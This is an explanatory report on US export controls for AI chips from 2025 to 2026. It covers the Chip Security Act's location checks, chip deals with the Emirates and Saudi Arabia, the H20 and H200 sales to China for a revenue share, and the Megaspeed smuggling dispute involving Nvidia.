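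A July 2025 version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have allowed several kinds of check, including site audits and certification by an American company that it still controlled every chip. The most technical option was a "ping", in which a trusted server in a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip moved from Abu Dhabi to Shanghai, more than 6,000 kilometres away, would take at least 60 milliseconds to reply to a server in Abu Dhabi.

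The checks would turn Sacks's promise to count the racks into a legal duty. They would not address remote access, because a chip in Abu Dhabi that a Chinese company rents remotely would pass every check.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Super Micro indictment a week earlier had given the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the tracking was feasible. He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to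 requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

By July 2026, supporters expected to add the bill and two others to the Senate's version of the annual defence policy act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on Senator Banks' website. The other two were the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment.

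As of December 3, 2026, Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said the defence act was appealing because Trump wants the military spending in it and would find it hard to veto. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing.

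### Emirati money and the Trump family's crypto company

Some White House officials shared the hawks' fear that the Emirates would pass technology to China. The New York Times reported in late 2025 that they were alarmed by the deal for 500,000 chips, which Sacks had championed, but that Trump approved it. It also reported that Sacks's policies had benefited his friends in Silicon Valley and possibly himself. His spokeswoman called the claim of a conflict of interest false, and a White House spokeswoman called him "an invaluable asset", according to Raw Story's *'Tech bros are out of control!'*, which summarises the Times investigation.

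An earlier New York Times investigation, in September 2025, concerned the president's family. World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family partly owns, issues a digital coin called USD1, meant to stay worth one dollar. MGX, an Emirati investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, used USD1 to pay for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance. The issuer can invest the dollars it receives for the coins and keep the interest, which at 4% would be $80 million a year while the coins stay in circulation. World Liberty co-founder Zach Witkoff, whose father, Steve Witkoff, was Trump's Middle East envoy, announced the transaction on May 1, 2025. Trump unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus two weeks later.

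The Times found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other. In January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that four days before Trump's inauguration, investors backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty. The company denied any connection with chip policy, and Trump said he had not known about the purchase.

There is good documentation of the payments and their dates, but not of an exchange of favours. The administration also had a policy reason to approve the chips, since Sacks wanted to sell them widely, whoever the buyer was. Trump still had a conflict of interest, whether or not there was a bargain, because he was deciding what a foreign official's company could buy while that official's money was enriching his family. The public did not know the full extent of this at the time.

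The question came up again in July 2026, when BIS promised to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, in a rule that eased exports to the Emirates. CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Lutnick to testify about it.

### Licences, chips and construction by late 2026

According to Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*, BIS issued the first licences under the Emirati agreement in the autumn of 2025, for several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, after American media had reported months of delays. Just Security had suggested that hawks might try to slow the licences, but the cuts at the National Security Council in May had left fewer of them able to do so. The backlog at BIS is at least as likely to explain the delays.

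The first approvals for the Gulf companies themselves came in November 2025, during a visit to Washington by the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman. G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The U.S. Department of Commerce said in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but did not list them. G42 said it would run its chips under a compliance system that BIS had approved. TrendForce estimated that 35,000 chips would use about 68 megawatts, so G42's approval covered only about a third of Stargate UAE's first stage.

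On May 8, 2026, Ambassador Al Otaiba announced that the first batch of advanced chips had reached the Emirates, but he did not say how many chips it contained (*Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo*, 2026).

BIS then removed many of its licensing requirements. Under the July rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the Emirati government, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 could receive AI chips without a licence. So could eight American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, and their subsidiaries in the Emirates. The exemption for G42 and Core42 lapses on April 6, 2027, and if they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep it. Other Emirati companies still needed licences.

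The rule weakened licence review, one of the hawks' main tools. Officials had argued over earlier licences for G42, partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce official said the new system left no room for such debates (Freifeld 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Washington could still withdraw the exemption, but it would now have to act to stop a shipment, whereas before it could simply withhold a licence.

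BIS justified the change partly by citing the Emirates' help in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. The war had also put the Stargate UAE campus at risk. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. The campus is near an air base that hosts American troops.

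In September, six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the Emirates were revising their plans (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). The first gigawatt would go ahead with better protection from air attack, but the rest would probably be spread over several sites, some underground. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and Nvidia said in October that its plans for the region "have not changed" (Combs, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*, 2026). Spreading out the campus would make it harder to destroy, but inspectors would have more sites to visit.

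The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres, saw two partly built buildings and no computing capacity in operation in an undated satellite image. On November 18, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) still listed the site as under construction, with the full gigawatt projected for early 2028.

Saudi Arabia was further behind its ambitions than the UAE. In November 2025 Humain said that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data centre with the company for his AI firm xAI. In September 2026 Al Eqtisadiah (2026), a Saudi business newspaper, reported that Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors and still aimed to build more than six gigawatts. The following month Humain and Nvidia announced a programme of about 27,000 chips, less than a twentieth of the 600,000. Hancock (2026)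 reported in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* that the first phase was due to start by the end of the year, with large deployments from mid-2027.

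## The sale of Nvidia's H20 chip to China for a share of the revenue

The hawks feared that American chips sent to the Gulf would reach China indirectly, but the administration let Nvidia sell the H20 to China directly. It reversed its own ban in July 2025 and agreed on the payment terms only in August, so the revenue share probably does not explain the change of policy.

### The ban and its reversal

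On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia had made the chip for China and had few other buyers, so it took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

Jensen Huang lobbied against the ban for the next three months. In May he called the export controls "a failure" that had spurred Nvidia's Chinese competitors, and on July 10 he met Trump at the White House. A few days later he announced that Nvidia was applying for licences and that the government had assured the company it would grant them, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China*. Lutnick said the decision was part of the negotiations with Beijing over rare earths. That link itself worried hawks, because once Washington had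 traded away a control, Beijing could ask it to do so again.

On July 28, twenty former officials and other national security experts wrote to Lutnick to object. They included Matt Pottinger and Diana Banks Thompson, a Pentagon official under Obama. They called the decision "a strategic misstep" that endangered America's economic and military lead in AI. Nvidia replied that such criticism was "misguided" and inconsistent with Trump's AI Action Plan.

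The two sides were closer on principle than they appear from the letter, because both used Chinese chips as the benchmark. Lutnick wanted to stay "one step ahead" of what China could build, so that China kept buying American chips. Moolenaar, as Nextgov also reported, wanted BIS to set its limits by comparing chips with what Chinese firms could make rather than with Nvidia's better products. They disagreed about whether the H20 was too far above the Chinese chips.

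### What the H20 could do

Lutnick called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best chip". The letter called it "a potent accelerator" of China's most advanced AI. Nvidia's specifications support both descriptions:

| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion 16-bit operations per second | 148 | 989 | 989 |
| TPP | about 2,400 | about 15,800 | about 15,800 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 80 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 3.35 | 4.8 |

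The H20 calculates at about 15% of the H100's speed, but it has 20% more memory and about 20% more memory bandwidth, which is the speed at which a chip moves data between its memory and its calculating circuits.

Training depends mostly on calculating speed, because the chip processes large batches of text together and uses each number it fetches from memory many times. A developer would need about 67,000 H20s to match the raw speed of 10,000 H100s, and would also have to pay for the extra electricity and connections.

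Inference is different, because a model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token the chip has to read through the model's weights again. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. For a single user, memory bandwidth then limits the two chips to roughly:

H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 tokens per second

H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 tokens per second

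The H20 loses this lead when it serves many people at once, because it can then use each weight it reads for several users, and calculating speed matters again. In this simplified example, the H100 overtakes it at a little over 40 users. The H100 also processes long prompts much faster.

Lutnick's ranking of the H20, behind the Blackwell chips, the H200 and the H100, was about right for calculating speed. The letter focused on inference, which had become more important since BIS set its limits. Reasoning models use a lot of inference because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers also use inference to train these models, which have to generate many attempts at a problem before they can learn from the good ones.

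### The case for keeping China dependent

The dealmakers mainly argued that sales would keep Chinese developers on American technology. Developers write software for Nvidia's chips using its programming platform, CUDA, and moving that software to Huawei's chips takes time and money. Lutnick told CNBC that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack".

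Krishnan's argument that the sales also took revenue from Huawei was weak for 2025. The letter cited $16 billion in Chinese orders for the H20. At a commonly estimated price of about $12,000 each, that is about 1.3 million chips, while Kessler put Huawei's output at no more than 200,000. Chinese companies could have bought everything Huawei made and still wanted H20s, so the sales would have taken little revenue from Huawei until it could make far more chips.

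The 1.3 million H20s would also have eased China's shortage considerably. Together they have the calculating speed of about 200,000 H100s, but the memory bandwidth of nearly 1.6 million. The letter's warning about China's computing power was therefore well founded, especially for companies that wanted to serve models to many users.

The signatories warned that making chips for China would worsen shortages in the United States, since Nvidia's products compete for the same factories and advanced memory. That argument applies to new production but not to the H20s Nvidia had already built, which American customers did not want.

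The military argument is harder to settle. The signatories expected the chips to help modernise the Chinese armed forces. Nvidia said the H20 would not enhance anyone's military capabilities and that the administration had "full visibility and authority" over every sale. But officials can know who bought a chip without knowing what the buyer runs on it. A company can use the same chip to run a shopping assistant and to analyse satellite pictures. How much military value the H20 would add is uncertain, and China's army could presumably get priority access to domestic chips anyway.

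Making the argument about dependence in public also risked a reaction from Beijing. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In August, officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, and the Financial Times reported that some Chinese leaders had found Lutnick's remarks insulting.

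Beijing's reaction suggests that Chinese officials also thought American chips would hold back Huawei, which gives the dealmakers some support. But it also makes the policy much less likely to work, because a government that fears dependence can limit purchases to what its companies need while its own industry catches up. China would then ease its chip shortage without the lasting dependence that was supposed to justify the sale.

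### The 15% share

Trump confirmed the revenue share on August 11. Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China, and AMD would pay the same share on its MI308 chip. Trump said he had asked Huang for 20% and they had settled on 15%. He described the H20 as obsolete.

Many hawks disliked the revenue-sharing arrangement more than the original reversal. Liza Tobin asked whether Lockheed Martin would next sell F-35 fighter jets to China for a 15% commission. A payment did not reduce any danger the chip posed, and there was no security reason to demand one if the chip was harmless. The arrangement also gave the government a financial interest in approving more sales.

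The deal faced two legal objections. The first was that the Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a harbour charge on exports was a tax under this clause because it depended on the value of the cargo and not on the services that the exporter used. A 15% cut of revenue has the same problem because it depends on the value of the sales. The second objection was that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 prohibits fees in connection with a licence application.

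The administration could argue that the money was neither a tax nor a fee because the companies had agreed to pay it. That is hard to accept, because Trump said he had asked for the payment in return for his approval. It was unclear whether a court would ever rule on the matter. Nvidia and AMD had the best standing to sue, but neither had much reason to challenge the government that was issuing its licences.

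On the orders cited in the letter, the government would have received:

15% × $16 billion = $2.4 billion

The government received far less than that. In late August, Nvidia told investors that officials expected at least 15% of the revenue from H20 sales but had not published a regulation requiring it. Nvidia sold no H20s to customers in China in the quarter that ended in July. In the following quarter it sold about $50 million worth of the chips, and it said that large orders had not come because of geopolitics and Chinese competition. Even if the arrangement had covered all of those sales, 15% would have been about $7.5 million, or about 0.3% of the larger sum.

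### From the H20 to the H200

Congress tried to address the supply problem through the GAIN AI Act, led by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. It would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. Nvidia said it already put American customers first, and Sacks opposed the measure too. In early December, House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final bill.

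On December 8, within days of that decision, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the U.S. government would take 25% of the revenue. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits.

The H200 weakened the dealmakers' earlier defence of the H20. It calculates as fast as the H100 and nearly seven times as fast as the H20, with more memory and bandwidth than either. China could use it for training as well as inference. The dealmakers' remaining defence was that Nvidia had better chips, but that has little bearing on what the H200 would add to a country that could not make equally good chips in large numbers.

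BIS set out the terms in January 2026. It would review licence applications case by case, rather than presume refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. An outside laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The seller had to show that American customers had enough supply, and it could ship no more than half as much of a product to China as it shipped to the United States. Buyers had to screen their own customers and promise not to put the chips to military use. These conditions addressed two of the letter's complaints, though the volume limit was generous for a chip that had already sold widely in America.

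The administration also changed how it would collect the money. The chips came from Taiwan and had to enter the United States for testing, so the administration could charge a 25% import tariff on them. The Constitution allows import duties. An opponent could still argue that a tariff aimed at chips bound for China is an export tax in practice, but the government's position was stronger than it had been with the H20.

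Beijing again held up sales. Sacks himself said in December that China seemed to be rejecting the H200 because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors. By May, Commerce had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, but none had received a shipment, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). On July 14, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that exports had been "minimal".

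In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records showing that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and that BIS had approved more than 879,000 (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Tencent, Alibaba and two other approved buyers, Baidu and BYD, are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the Pentagon added some buyers only after BIS had approved their licences.

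If all the approved chips were as fast as the H200, they would amount to more than seventeen times the diffusion rule's cap of 50,000 H100s for a friendly country. Some were AMD chips, so the true multiple may be lower. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026, and the records mark them "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The total therefore counts chips Washington was willing to sell to China rather than chips delivered there.

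The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff at BIS to speed up H200 approvals. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that Commerce had added no Chinese companies to the Entity List since October 2025. Reuters reported, in an article carried by AsiaOne, that the department had held off on listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

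### Nvidia, Megaspeed and the cabinet dispute

In November 2026 the debate shifted from chips that Commerce had approved to chips that may have reached China without approval.

Megaspeed reportedly bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips and has been accused of illegally sending some of them to China. The company said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of this. BIS began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and later passed the case to the Justice Department, according to Catalini and Rugaber's *NVIDIA SCANDAL SPARKS TRUMP CABINET SPLIT*. The New York Times reported that Kessler had abruptly stopped an investigation after Nvidia intervened. A person familiar with the bureau's work told the Associated Press that Nvidia had not intervened.

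Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce for failing to act. He said the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, but "Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). Lutnick had resisted action because he feared escalating the trade war, according to sources cited in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). They also said Bessent confronted him at a White House meeting. Commerce said no such conversation took place.

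Bessent was an unlikely hawk. In April he had reportedly enforced the orders not to upset Beijing, and he and Lutnick had been rivals since both sought the Treasury job. His account of the policy also did not match the licences. He said Trump had made it "very clear" that China should receive no Nvidia chips above the H100, according to Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed* (2026), but Trump had announced H200 sales eleven months earlier. Bessent may have been comparing the chips by calculating speed, which is the same for both, but the H200 is clearly better for inference.

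*Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that Commerce issued its rule on remote access on November 16 and had restricted seven Asian firms by the end of the month. Nvidia's board set up a committee on national security and export controls, and it brought Huang back on November 23, after Trump intervened. The board said that input from senior officials had satisfied it that his return posed no security risk. *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security* (Tatlow, 2026) reports that the company also created the post of chief compliance officer.

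Trump's involvement raised another conflict of interest. China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026) cites a Reuters estimate that he owned between $11 million and $55 million of Nvidia stock. The White House said that outside institutions managed his investments and that neither he nor his family could direct them. Lawmakers who objected to Huang's return called on Congress to pass the Chip Security Act.

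On December 1, Huang told House investigators that Nvidia had complied with the law and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips. By the end of the eleven-hour interview, he had agreed that some Nvidia chips had reached China, according to Meeks, quoted in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). Both statements can be true, since other buyers may have diverted chips. Commerce investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. Nvidia said it stopped selling to Megaspeed voluntarily the next month, without a formal warning from the government.

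Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, repeated the admission in public two days later. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the Senate Banking Committee, as Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing*. He now accepted the basic claim that Nvidia had denied to Hammond in 2025, but not that the company had broken any rules.

The admission does less to settle the dispute over the H20 and H200, because Commerce had authorised those sales. Tracking chips or blacklisting Megaspeed would not stop a licensed shipment to Tencent. In a letter of December 3, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, wrote that China was getting American chips both through "illicit diversion" and through sales that Commerce had approved (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Requests Senate Banking & Commerce Committees Jointly Convene Public Hearing*,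 2026).

Lutnick had agreed to testify on December 10 but then withdrew. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, called the withdrawal "troubling and potentially telling". On December 3 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced that Lutnick would appear voluntarily on December 17. The committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not.
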